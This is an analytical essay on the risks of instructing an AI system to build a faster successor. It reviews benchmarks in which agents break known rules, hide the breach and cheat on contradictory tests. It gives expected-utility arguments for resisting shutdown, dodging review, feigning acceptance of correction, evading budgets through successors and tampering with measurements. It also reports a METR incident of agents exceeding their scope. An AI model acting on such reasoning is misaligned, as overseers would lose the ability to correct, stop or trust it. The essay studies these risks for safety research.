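Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, although the raters' figure is inflated because their ratings were also used to decide which questions to keep. The stronger models seldom missed a constraint and more often applied one that wasn't there. This is the better mistake when the first goal is to build a faster successor, because a system that keeps an unnecessary check loses only a little speed.

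Constraints are harder to spot in practice than in a choice between two labelled options. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. A request to delete old documents to free up space, for example, tacitly excludes active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks, and on average it met 72.7% of the requirements in a task. These figures understate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the study kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and did not let the models ask questions. Models often acted before looking for information that would have revealed the requirement. A system redesigning itself could easily make the same mistake, since the reason for an odd-looking step may appear only in the record of some old failure.

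The results also bear on whether a system able to redesign itself would therefore understand its makers. GPT-5 met every requirement in 44.9% of the tasks, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did so in 20.5% and 33.7%. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on needs that a user implies but does not state. The models struggled to offer useful further help after finishing a task, and six standard benchmarks poorly predicted which models could do it. Newer models may well score higher on all these tests, but a company could not safely infer from a model's engineering skill that it would also notice what an engineer forgot to mention.

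### Rules that agents know and break

Agents sometimes break a constraint they have noticed. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) put AI agents in realistic work environments where an internal document contained a rule and the user's request could be completed only by overriding somebody else's authority, such as a customer's consent. The user then left, and whenever the agent stopped early, the test software prompted it to continue. Almost all the violations happened after the agent had come across the rule, and in most of the runs that the researchers judged, it had written the rule down first. Its final report often didn't mention the violation.

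This is good evidence against assuming that a system that knows what was meant will act on it, but the agents do not look much like Bensinger's genie. They seem to have given the user's request too much weight, and they broke a rule less often when the user had stated it than when it was only in a document. A company that presses a system for speed and puts its safety rules only in the design documents would create a similar situation.

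*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. The agents rarely denied the contradiction, yet the five models that cheated did so in 88% of the relevant runs. When the researchers added one sentence stating whether the test or the specification took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise found that models that had cheated on a task said the user would not want them to. Adding a sentence is an easy fix when developers know what it should say, but in the cases that worry Bostrom, nobody has thought of it.

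### Asking the system first

If a system understands its makers, they can ask what it plans to do before it changes anything. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* recommends asking a system how it would interpret various commands, and asking again as it gets smarter. This works only if the system at least roughly tries to comply and improves slowly enough for people to keep up. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that such a system can be safe even with imperfect motives, because what matters most is that it rejects options for rogue behaviour. It could build an acceptable successor without sharing all its makers' values, as long as it refused to remove their log or their stop button.

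A language model is unlikely to misread "faster" in the crudest ways. Few would build a successor that answers every question with "I don't know", and discussing the task with the model beforehand would expose many subtler mistakes. That discussion helps less if later training rewards only speed, because training can change what the system does without changing what it knows about its makers.

Some of the gaps also exist because the makers never decided what they wanted. They may not have decided, for example, how much accuracy they would give up to halve the response time, and different people on the team might give different answers. Value learning, in which an AI works out people's preferences from evidence, faces the same difficulty because the preference does not exist yet. A system that understood its makers well would recognise this and ask them to decide, but the instruction "build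 a faster version of yourself" does not require it to ask.

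## What would the system do to reach the goal, and would a limit on the goal prevent it?

Even a system that understood its makers well would need resources to build a faster successor, such as processors to test designs on, money to pay for them and time to finish. Obtaining these is an instrumental goal, and it could bring the system into conflict with people its instructions don't mention.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He listed several "drives", tendencies that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a chess-playing robot. Without careful design, he says, it will resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources in order to serve its goal of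 playing chess. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't usually feel an urge to file their tax returns, but they file them because failing to would interfere with other things they want. The arguments below are about reasons of that kind.

### From speed to processors, money and survival

Consider again the agent with U = −T, where T is the successor's average time in seconds. Suppose each design it tests is equally likely to take any time between five and ten seconds. If it tests n designs and keeps the fastest, the expected time is

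5 + 5/(n + 1) seconds.

This is 5.5 seconds after 9 tests, 5.05 after 99 and 5.005 after 999. Each test helps less than the one before but still helps, and U includes no penalty for testing. The agent therefore gains from more computing power however much it already has. It also gains from money, which buys processors and the electricity to run them.

The agent also has a reason to stay switched on. Suppose it expects to finish a five-second successor, but there is a 10% chance that its makers will switch it off first and keep using the old ten-second system. Its expected utility is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−10) = −5.5. Preventing the shutdown would raise this to −5, the same gain it could get by increasing its tests from nine to infinity.

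This calculation doesn't require the agent to value its own existence. An agent that builds successors is unusual because its job is to make its own replacement. Bostrom notes that software agents can copy themselves easily, so they may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. Once a successor with the same goal is running, the makers can switch off the old system without lowering U. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the project, but it needs to protect itself only while the project depends on it. The next section covers whether the successor would keep the same goal.

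The agent has a reason to avoid interference from its makers, because their restrictions can rule out its fastest design. If they reject every design that keeps no log, the fastest one left can't be faster than the original fastest, and it may be slower. A budget cut or an extra accuracy test has the same effect. The agent therefore gains from avoiding its makers' reviews, unless the reviewers also help it, for instance by finding bugs that slow its designs down.

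These reasons don't determine which methods the agent will use. The easiest way to get another thousand processors may be to ask for them, and a system whose makers usually grant its requests has little reason to steal. Bostrom warns against relying on this, because an agent that cooperates only as a means to its goal would stop once it expected another method to work better. He also says that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or that competes with equally powerful agents. Both conditions are likely to apply to a system built in the near future.

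Real systems also may not choose their actions by comparing expected utilities at all. Omohundro argues that they will come to do so, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money on every journey. He expects a self-improving system to find and remove such faults in itself. Bostrom is more cautious about a related argument, that bets can exploit an agent with inconsistent beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to be offered such bets loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and it may save effort. The arithmetic above therefore describes an agent that consistently pursues speed, and it is only a rough guide to a language model asked to make its code faster.

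*Instrumental Convergence?*, a sceptical philosophy paper, points out that Bostrom recommends humility about a superintelligence's goals but not about its means. This is a fair objection to predictions about an agent whose goal nobody knows, but it is weaker here because the makers chose the goal and the argument starts from it.

### Which reasons remain when the task has an end

On the single-task reading, the utility is 1 if a five-second successor exists and 0 if not. Most of the same reasons still apply, but for less time.

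| Instrumental goal | Speed as an open-ended goal | One five-second successor |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Always useful | Useful until a design meets the target |
| More money | Always useful | Useful up to the cost of finding and running that design |
| Staying switched on | Useful until a successor can continue the work | Useful until the successor is running |
| Freedom from interference | Useful for as long as the work continues | Useful until nobody can block the successor |

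Only accumulating resources endlessly seems to need an open-ended goal. Bostrom makes a similar distinction. He expects an agent to place a very high value on improving its own intelligence if its goals are "fairly unbounded" and it could become the first superintelligence. His argument for self-preservation requires only a final goal that extends some way into the future, so it applies even to a task that takes a week.

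During that week, the limited agent can have as strong a reason to avoid shutdown as the unlimited one. A 10% chance of being switched off lowers its expected utility from 1 to 0.9, and it has nothing else to weigh against the loss. The limit helps mainly because a small task needs few resources. If the agent can find a five-second design on the machines it already has, it gains nothing from taking over others.

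Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) restate the general argument more strongly in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, writing that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever the initial goal. They cite Omohundro and Bostrom for this claim, so it adds little independent support. Their wording also does not distinguish an agent that needs to run uninterrupted for a week from one that would gain from every processor on Earth.

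### Why not tell it to stop?

A participant in a LessWrong discussion objected that stories about runaway machines seem to depend on engineers being able to specify a difficult task but not an easy one. To make a system improve itself, its builders have to tell it in detail what counts as an improvement. If they can do that, the participant argued, they should also be able to tell it when to stop. Someone who can define a paperclip for a machine can surely ask for only ten. And if the machine's only goal is to follow its instructions, it has no reason to do more than they require.

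An AI whose goal concerns only one computer can still use resources outside that computer to reach it. In an example very close to this thought experiment, the participant asked why an AI told by engineers to optimize its software on a particular supercomputer would decide to consume the universe. Another participant replied that the AI would use outside resources to research the theory of computation, because the results would help it optimize the software. Bostrom likewise argues that an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to calculate better plans for the planet and to defend it.

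A third participant noticed that the two sides were imagining different machines. The objector meant a program that does a job and then displays a prompt, while his critics meant an agent that maximizes U, with any limits included in U as penalties. The objection is a good reply to the critics if the machine is of the first kind. Ordinary software routinely stops because its programmers put the stopping rule in the code that runs it, not in a goal it pursues. For example, a company can run a language model for 200 steps and then stop it, whether or not the model has a goal of stopping.

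But a system that works on its own design may be able to edit the code containing that rule. If stopping at step 200 would leave the successor unfinished, the goal gives the system a reason to raise the limit.

In the same discussion, the objector had said that faulty software usually just fails to do its job. His critics replied that most faults that reach users are in software that works well enough to sell. Buffer overflows, for example, in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it, have caused many security failures in programs that otherwise did what their buyers wanted. Similarly, a self-improving system could be very good at making itself faster and still have a badly written stopping rule. The difficulty in writing that rule is specifying what the system must have achieved, and how, before it stops. The comparison with ordinary software shows that such a mistake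 is possible, but not that it is likely.

### A target of "twice as fast"

The makers might replace "faster" with "twice as fast", which removes the incentive to keep increasing the successor's speed indefinitely. But like Bostrom's agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, the system can never be completely certain that it has finished.

Suppose the system has built a successor and is 99% sure that it answers in five seconds or less, so the expected utility is 0.99. A second round of tests raises the probability to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to the expected utility, and a third raises it to 99.99%, which adds 0.0009. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes any gain, however small, if it loses nothing by doing so. More processors would let it run more tests, so it again has a reason to acquire resources without limit.

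Bostrom adds the condition that using the extra resources must not lower the agent's utility. If each round of tests lowered utility by 0.001, the agent would run the second round and skip the third. A small loss is enough to stop the endless checking, so the example is much less alarming than it first appears.

The makers still have to choose which resources to penalize the agent for using. If U counts only processors rented on the company's account, the agent can keep testing on processors it obtains elsewhere without penalty. A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a broader version of this remedy, in which each additional action brings the agent a smaller benefit and a larger penalty. Someone replied that the agent might still expand early to protect its future work from anyone who could deactivate it. That reply is convincing for a goal that lasts years, but less so for one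 the agent expects to complete tomorrow.

### Satisficers

Another way to end the checking is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts a good enough plan, instead of a maximizer, which always looks for the highest expected utility. A satisficer with a 95% threshold would accept any plan at least that likely to produce a five-second successor. Once it was 99% sure that it had succeeded, it would have no reason to run more tests.

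Stuart Armstrong found a gap in this idea in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He argued that a satisficer can meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer with the same utility function. The maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E(U, given a maximizer) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer),

where E means the expected value. If a plan that meets the target is complicated and self-modification is easy, becoming a maximizer is the simpler way to meet it.

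The argument is a particular problem for a system told to build a successor, because it has to build another AI anyway, while a system that makes paperclips would have to go out of its way to do so. Suppose the system can either design a five-second successor itself, with a 96% chance of success, or write a successor that pursues speed without limit and leave the rest to it, with a 99% chance. Both plans pass the threshold, so a satisficer could choose either, although the second replaces a limited task with an open-ended one.

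In the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one reader described a case in which a satisficer has to change itself. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a round where the show offers her 9 and then, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would wait for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss. Another reader noted that she wouldn't need to change if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it. But that strategy would still require her to refuse the 9, as a maximizer would.

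The title of Armstrong's post is too strong for most of these cases. A satisficer is generally indifferent between the unlimited successor and any other plan that meets its threshold, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the outcome depends on the order of its search. This is still a problem for the makers, because their threshold doesn't exclude the plan they most want to avoid.

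Several commenters preferred putting the limit in the utility function. One proposed a function that equals 1 only when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. A similar function for speed might equal 1 only if the successor, and anything it later builds, answers in four to five seconds. A successor that kept getting faster would soon leave this range, so the agent would have a reason not to build one. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It could therefore have the problem of endless checking, unless checking lowered its utility.

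### Budgets and deadlines

A budget limits the means directly. For example, the makers could tell the system to use no more than 1,000 processor-hours. If it needs 5,000 hours to find a five-second design, it should report that it can't finish. But it might use 50 hours to write a successor that has no budget and let the successor use the 5,000. The original system would have used only 50 hours, which meets the rule as worded.

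Omohundro describes this kind of evasion when he discusses attempts to forbid self-improvement. Designers might keep a system away from its own code or give it a revulsion against changing that code. He expects a powerful system to treat either measure as a problem to solve. It might build "proxy agents" for computations it can't do itself, or add a new layer of software on top of the code it mustn't touch. He concludes that preventing self-improvement is hopeless and that it would be better to make sure self-improving systems behave well. His conclusion assumes a system clever enough to get past every barrier, so the makers of a weaker system have no reason to give up on prevention so early.

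The budget would bind the successor only if it covered everything the system builds and everything those systems build in turn. If all the work ran on the company's own machines, the company could add up the processor-hours. It would be harder to decide whether the budget should include an outside program that the system merely persuaded someone to run.

A deadline limits which outcomes count toward the agent's goal. If U depends only on the successor's running time at noon on Friday, the agent gains nothing from resources that arrive on Saturday or from staying switched on over the weekend. This removes the motive for many long-term plans, but it also removes any reason to shut down a hundred rented machines on Friday afternoon or to avoid a shortcut whose harm appears on Monday. A successor with no deadline of its own could also keep operating after Friday.

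Making the agent impatient is not a substitute for a deadline. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future at a constant exponential rate. It now gives almost no weight to resources gained far in the future, but it discounts the effort of acquiring them then by the same factor, so it may never reach a point at which expansion stops being worthwhile.

Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting the system itself by giving it narrow knowledge, allowing it only a small range of actions, or letting it plan only a short time ahead. This is more robust than writing a deadline into the goal, because a system that can't form a long plan won't carry one out, whatever its utility function rewards. But each successor must be restricted too, and one that plans further ahead might be better at designing fast systems.

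The makers can also enforce limits from outside, with spending controls and isolated computers. In July 2026, OpenAI gave AI agents a hacking test in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of these supposedly isolated agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though agents recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They weren't improving themselves, and they seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, but the incident is evidence that a narrow test objective can lead agents to exceed their authorised scope.

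The incident fits the single-task column of the table better than Omohundro's picture of a machine that accumulates resources for its own future. In a June report on AI agents, METR (2026) had found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

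### Quantilizers

The limits so far restrict what counts as success or what resources the agent may use. Another approach restricts how hard the agent searches for a plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent of this kind called a quantilizer, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designers first choose a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability, such as how likely a human engineer would be to choose it. The quantilizer then ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the best few per cent, weighted by those probabilities.

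Suppose the base distribution contains a million equally likely plans for a faster successor, and 100 of them would cause a disaster. An engineer who picked a plan at random would have a 0.0001 chance of causing a disaster. A quantilizer that uses the best 1% picks at random from the 10,000 plans with the fastest successors. In the worst case, whatever makes the 100 disastrous plans dangerous also makes their successors fast, so all 100 are among those 10,000, and the chance of disaster is 100/10,000, or 0.01. A maximizer would take the plan with the fastest successor, and if that plan were one of the 100, disaster would be certain.

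The same reasoning gives a general limit. If q is the fraction of plans that the quantilizer uses, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. As long as harm counts as a cost that is never below zero,

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of an ordinary plan)/q.

With q = 0.1, the expected harm can grow at most tenfold, and with q = 0.01, at most a hundredfold. Unlike a list of conditions, this limit doesn't require the designers to know which plans are harmful or why.

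A quantilizer may give up little speed compared with a maximizer. If running times are spread evenly between five and ten seconds, the best 1% of designs take 5 to 5.05 seconds, so the quantilizer's choice takes 5.025 seconds on average, compared with 5 for a maximizer's. The quantilizer gives up more if the makers are hoping for a rare breakthrough, because a design that appears once in a million ordinary plans has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being its choice.

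A discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose the system makes a new choice from the best 1% of plans in each of three rounds of redesign. Any particular sequence of three plans could become up to a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as it would be if engineers chose the plans. The bound would then offer no protection against a sequence that engineers would produce once in a million attempts.

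The first goal creates a more basic difficulty, because the plan that the quantilizer picks is itself a plan to build an AI system. MIRI considers the objection that a limited agent might hand its work to a maximizer. It answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is "bizarre" under the base distribution. That works for a system asked to cure cancer, since few doctors would begin by building an unlimited optimizer. But an engineer asked for a faster AI system might reasonably write a program that searches for faster designs. Such plans would be ordinary, so the quantilizer could easily pick one. Choosing at random would limit which plan the quantilizer picked, but not how hard the resulting program searched.

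The inequality would still hold, but the bound it gives might be too weak to be useful. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 leads to disaster, the chance of disaster after quantilizing is at most 1%. If one in 100 does, the bound is 100%. To tell which case applies, the makers would need to know how often ordinary engineering plans for a capable self-improving successor end badly, and past engineering projects provide hardly any evidence about that.

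## Would the successor keep the goal of the system that built it?

The makers choose a goal only for the first system. Its successor pursues whatever goal the first system gives it, on purpose or by accident. If the instruction is read as open-ended, so that each version builds the next, a change of goal at one step would affect every later version.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

Omohundro argued that a capable agent would try to keep its goal even if no one told it to. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he summarized the argument with the example of an agent whose goal is to play good chess, which should resist a new goal that would make it play less chess. His 2008 talk describes an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it works against what it used to care about.

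The agent judges such a change by the goal it has now. Suppose the agent with U = −T has the open-ended goal, so T is the running time of the last version in the series. It can build a speed-only successor, which shares its goal and would eventually reach four seconds, or a careful successor, which also values accuracy and would stop at six. It rates the speed-only successor at −4 and the careful one at −6, so it builds the speed-only one. That the careful successor would be satisfied with six seconds does not affect the choice.

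Omohundro expected such an agent to study itself closely before changing anything, since a subtle mistake could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He also expected it to write out its goal explicitly, because builders often leave a goal implicit in complicated code, where a later version could easily alter it while trying to make the code more efficient.

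All this helps the makers if they chose the goal well, but the agent protects a badly chosen goal just as firmly. Suppose they notice after a month that U ignores accuracy and want to give the agent the careful successor's goal instead. The agent rates this correction at −6, the same as a vandal's attempt to slow it down to six seconds, and it has the same reason to resist both. Researchers who work on corrigibility, an agent's acceptance of correction or shutdown, try to remove that reason.

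Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage. It might also add a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would harm its other goals, and show that desire to others to deter attacks. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he adds that a system may accept a new goal if the alternative is very likely to be worse for its present goal.

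This gives the makers some leverage. Suppose the agent believes that if it refuses the correction, there is a 40% chance that the makers will switch it off and go back to the ten-second system. Refusing is worth 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × (−10) = −6.4, and accepting is worth −6, so it accepts. But if it could pretend to accept and keep U, that would be worth −4. The threat therefore works only if the makers can check which goal the agent really has.

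On the single-task reading, the agent has much less reason to pass its goal on. Its utility is 1 once a five-second successor exists, whatever that successor goes on to do. If two designs both meet the target but only one keeps the makers' other priorities, the agent is indifferent between them. The makers avoid a series of successors that all pursue speed, but they can't be sure what the one successor will pursue.

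### Three agents and one tempting rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they studied.

In their model, at each time step the agent acts in the world and also picks either a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) or a new utility function for the next step. It can make any change at any time. A real system would have less freedom, but a proof that the agent will not misuse its freedom also covers agents with less of it.

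Each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the scores of later steps by higher and higher powers of a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. A constant score s therefore has a total value of

s + γs + γ²s + … = s/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, honest work that earns 0.6 a step is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6. Now suppose the agent can rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores 1. The rewritten agent has no reason to work, and the old function would give its behaviour perhaps 0.1 a step. The three kinds of agent value this rewrite differently (the values count from the step at which the rewritten version takes over):

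| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to act in the future | Value of honest work | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have then | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the rewrite. Always doing so is an optimal policy for it (Theorem 14), because no policy can get more than 1 unit of utility per step, or 1/(1 − γ) in total. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function, so it sets the function to 1 for everything and stops caring about chess. It might then be harmless and not mind being switched off, or it might care only about surviving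 to keep its perfect score and try to stop anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

The ignorant agent predicts that it will go on working as before whatever it does to itself, so it values both options at 6, although the rewrite would leave it with 1. Theorem 15 shows that no self-modification changes the value this agent calculates. The agent therefore has no reason to damage itself, but it may do so by accident.

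The realistic agent refuses the rewrite because it correctly predicts that the rewritten version would stop working, and it judges that result by its current utility function. Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function.

The proof starts with an agent that has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of adopting the policy. Keeping the old policy avoids this loss, so an optimal agent rejects the new one. Any policy it does adopt must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

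The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012, that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties at random. The theorem still allows the agent to change its code. Everitt and colleagues mention that some changes may be beneficial, such as one that saves computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. Most people who ask for a faster version presumably have this kind of change in mind.

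### What the theorems leave out

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological". They measure performance by the original utility function, so an agent that correctly maximizes it does well by definition. If the function is U = −T, the theorem describes an agent that will keep pursuing short running times through any number of rewrites, even if accuracy falls.

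A more serious omission, for a system told to become faster, is tampering with the measurement. Suppose the utility function reads the running time from a clock. The agent can leave the function unchanged and set the clock to always show zero. If a reading of zero earns the top score of 1 at every step, the realistic agent values tampering at 10, the same 10 points that tempted the hedonistic agent, and honest work at 6, so it tampers. It keeps its original goal but does not produce a faster system. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that their result does not rule this out, since their chess player could still alter the chess program to report wins.

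Omohundro discusses a similar case, a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing. He thinks the problem disappears if the utility function refers to what the designers want to happen in the world. But the makers of a faster system would then have to define "a useful answer, sooner" without relying on any instrument the system can access, which is much harder than telling it to read a clock.

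The theorems also assume that the agent's scores and observations do not depend directly on the changes it makes to itself. "Build a faster version of yourself" breaks this assumption because it rewards the agent for changing itself. Theorem 16 better fits a chess player that can also edit its code. The informal argument still applies, since a realistic agent given this first goal would judge each successor by the goal it has now. But the theorem no longer implies that the agent makes only harmless changes.

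Even a realistic agent may remove features that its makers need. For example, they might start it with a rough goal and let it revise the goal as it learns more about what they want. The agent judges the future by its current rough goal, so it has a reason to build a successor that no longer revises that goal. It may also stop occasionally trying actions that look worse than the alternatives. Trying them slightly worsens its results on average, but it is one way for an agent to discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

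### Small mistakes that grow

Theorem 16 applies only to an agent that never makes a mistake. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the same model but let the agent's choices fall short of the best possible value by a small amount, ε. They found that even a tiny ε can allow a very large loss later.

With γ = 0.9, the most any agent can earn is 10. Let ε be 0.01, a thousandth of that. The agent might then adopt a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and never does anything useful again. The loss from step 67 onwards is 10, the largest possible, but discounting reduces it to 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, at the first step. This is less than ε, so the agent still meets the definition of nearly perfect.

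The general rule comes from the same calculation. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the first step, and the agent's total error there is at most ε. The expected loss at step t can therefore be as large as

ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

In the example, this limit is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and 10 from step 67. An agent that makes equally small mistakes but cannot modify itself never falls more than 0.01 short at any step. The decay is faster when the agent gives future rewards less weight. With γ = 0.5, an agent can earn at most 2, and the possible loss reaches 2 by the ninth step.

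Imperfect knowledge does not have this effect. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that always choose the action they judge best, but have a slightly wrong utility function, have a slightly wrong picture of their environment, or discount the future too steeply. Such an agent's error causes some loss, but the loss does not grow, because the agent never adopts a successor it judges to be worse and its judgment is almost correct. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9.

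A loss that stays constant can still be large. If the utility function is wrong by as much as 0.3 per step, the limit on the loss is 6 out of a possible 10. A first goal that rewards speed and ignores accuracy could easily be that far from what the makers want. The result is therefore reassuring if the goal is almost right, but much less so if it leaves out something important.

Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and do not claim that every such agent would decay this badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit, that nobody can correct it, and that its errors have a fixed maximum size. A real system would probably make many small errors and a few large ones. Almost nothing goes wrong by the agent's own discounted goal, since the total loss is never more than ε. But people who care about step 67 as much as step 1 do lose, and they may have given the agent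 a discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computing power.

Makers could stop the decay by testing each version and restoring the last good one, but only if their tests detected the decay. The successor in the example would pass any behavioural test of 66 steps or fewer.

### Would the system refuse to build a successor?

Omohundro and Everitt assume that an agent can tell whether a successor shares its goal. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself probably could not ensure that its successor shared its goal, and so would have good reason not to build one. He argues that a more capable AI with different goals threatens the AI that built it for the same reasons it threatens people. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect steel. The new AI then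 starts taking apart the hardware its creator runs on.

The paperclip AI could try giving its successor a copy of its own goal. But if each system gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor would be a more capable competitor. The two systems could instead share a single score, so that paperclips made by either count for both. Salib thinks that even this would fail, because training a system on a score may not make that score its goal.

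The successor might not keep its builder's goal because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that only correlated with a high score during training. A system rewarded for making paperclips might learn to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same score, might learn to value casting instead because casting is more efficient. The successor would make more paperclips, but the result would be a disaster by the first system's goal of bending metal.

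Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect every key it found. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

A goal learned in this way is spread across billions of weights, and nobody knows how to find it and copy it into another network. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people. He argues that noticing the danger is easier than improving AI, since most people can follow the argument, and that aligning the improved AI is hardest. A system would therefore probably see the risk before it could align a successor, and it would wait. He predicts that progress will pause when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if AI systems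 can influence the decision.

Salib accepts that speeding up a system through better hardware alone is a limited and fairly low-risk change. But even this might alter the system's priorities. He compares it to a simulated human brain running at enormous speed, which would find the rest of the world very slow and would need different ways of solving problems. The comparison is persuasive for a millionfold speedup, but much less so for a doubling of speed.

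One reply is that the pause would not protect people for long if the system solved the alignment problem for itself. It could then build successors that shared its goals, whether or not people wanted those goals. Salib agrees that such a system would improve itself as far as it could, but he answers that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too.

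The pause might also delay the wrong systems most. An agent whose goal is U = −T has only one number to preserve, and it may be able to show that a small change to its code doesn't affect how it uses that number. An agent whose goals include accuracy, caution and following its makers' wishes has far more to check, so it should pause for longer. But even a simple goal may be hard to pass on if the agent is a neural network, because whatever the network learned from the formula −T could be as hard to find as any other learned goal.

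Salib's argument is weakest when the system's goal is to build the successor. The paperclip AI loses its paperclips if its successor turns against it. But an agent whose only task is to build a five-second successor has its full utility of 1 as soon as it succeeds, even if the successor then deletes it.

An agent with the open-ended goal would prefer a successor that keeps trying to increase speed, but it still does worse by refusing to build one that won't. If it refuses, the running time stays at ten seconds, worth −10. A five-second successor that immediately stops pursuing speed is worth −5, as long as it does not slow itself down again. The agent would refuse only if it expected the successor to end up slower than the system it replaced. A first goal of building a faster version therefore removes most of the caution that Salib expects from other systems.

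Salib's argument regains some force if training has given the system its own goal. A question-answering system might have learned to value high marks on accuracy tests, for example, and a faster successor that did not value accuracy would set back that goal. The system might openly refuse to build one, which would do little harm. But Salib also imagines AI systems that prevent people from building better ones by corrupting those people's data and adding bugs to their code. A system told to build its replacement would have plenty of opportunities to do this. It could also try to give the successor its learned goal instead of the one its makers chose.

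AI models have shown little sign so far of a general refusal to help improve AI. By Anthropic's own rating, its models already lead about a quarter of its AI research. This is weak evidence against Salib, because his prediction is about systems that weigh their own goals and decide for themselves whether to improve. He considers tools that people use to improve AI a serious danger, but he does not count them as self-improving systems. An engineer who asks a model to speed up training code is using it as such a tool.

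### What models pass on to the models they train

One way to build a successor is to train a new model on text that the old one writes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this can transfer a trait from the old model to the new one even when the text is unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines when the effect occurs, mainly in the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B.

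The researchers first told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. They then gave the student 50 differently worded prompts, such as a question about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and counted how many replies named the teacher's favourite.

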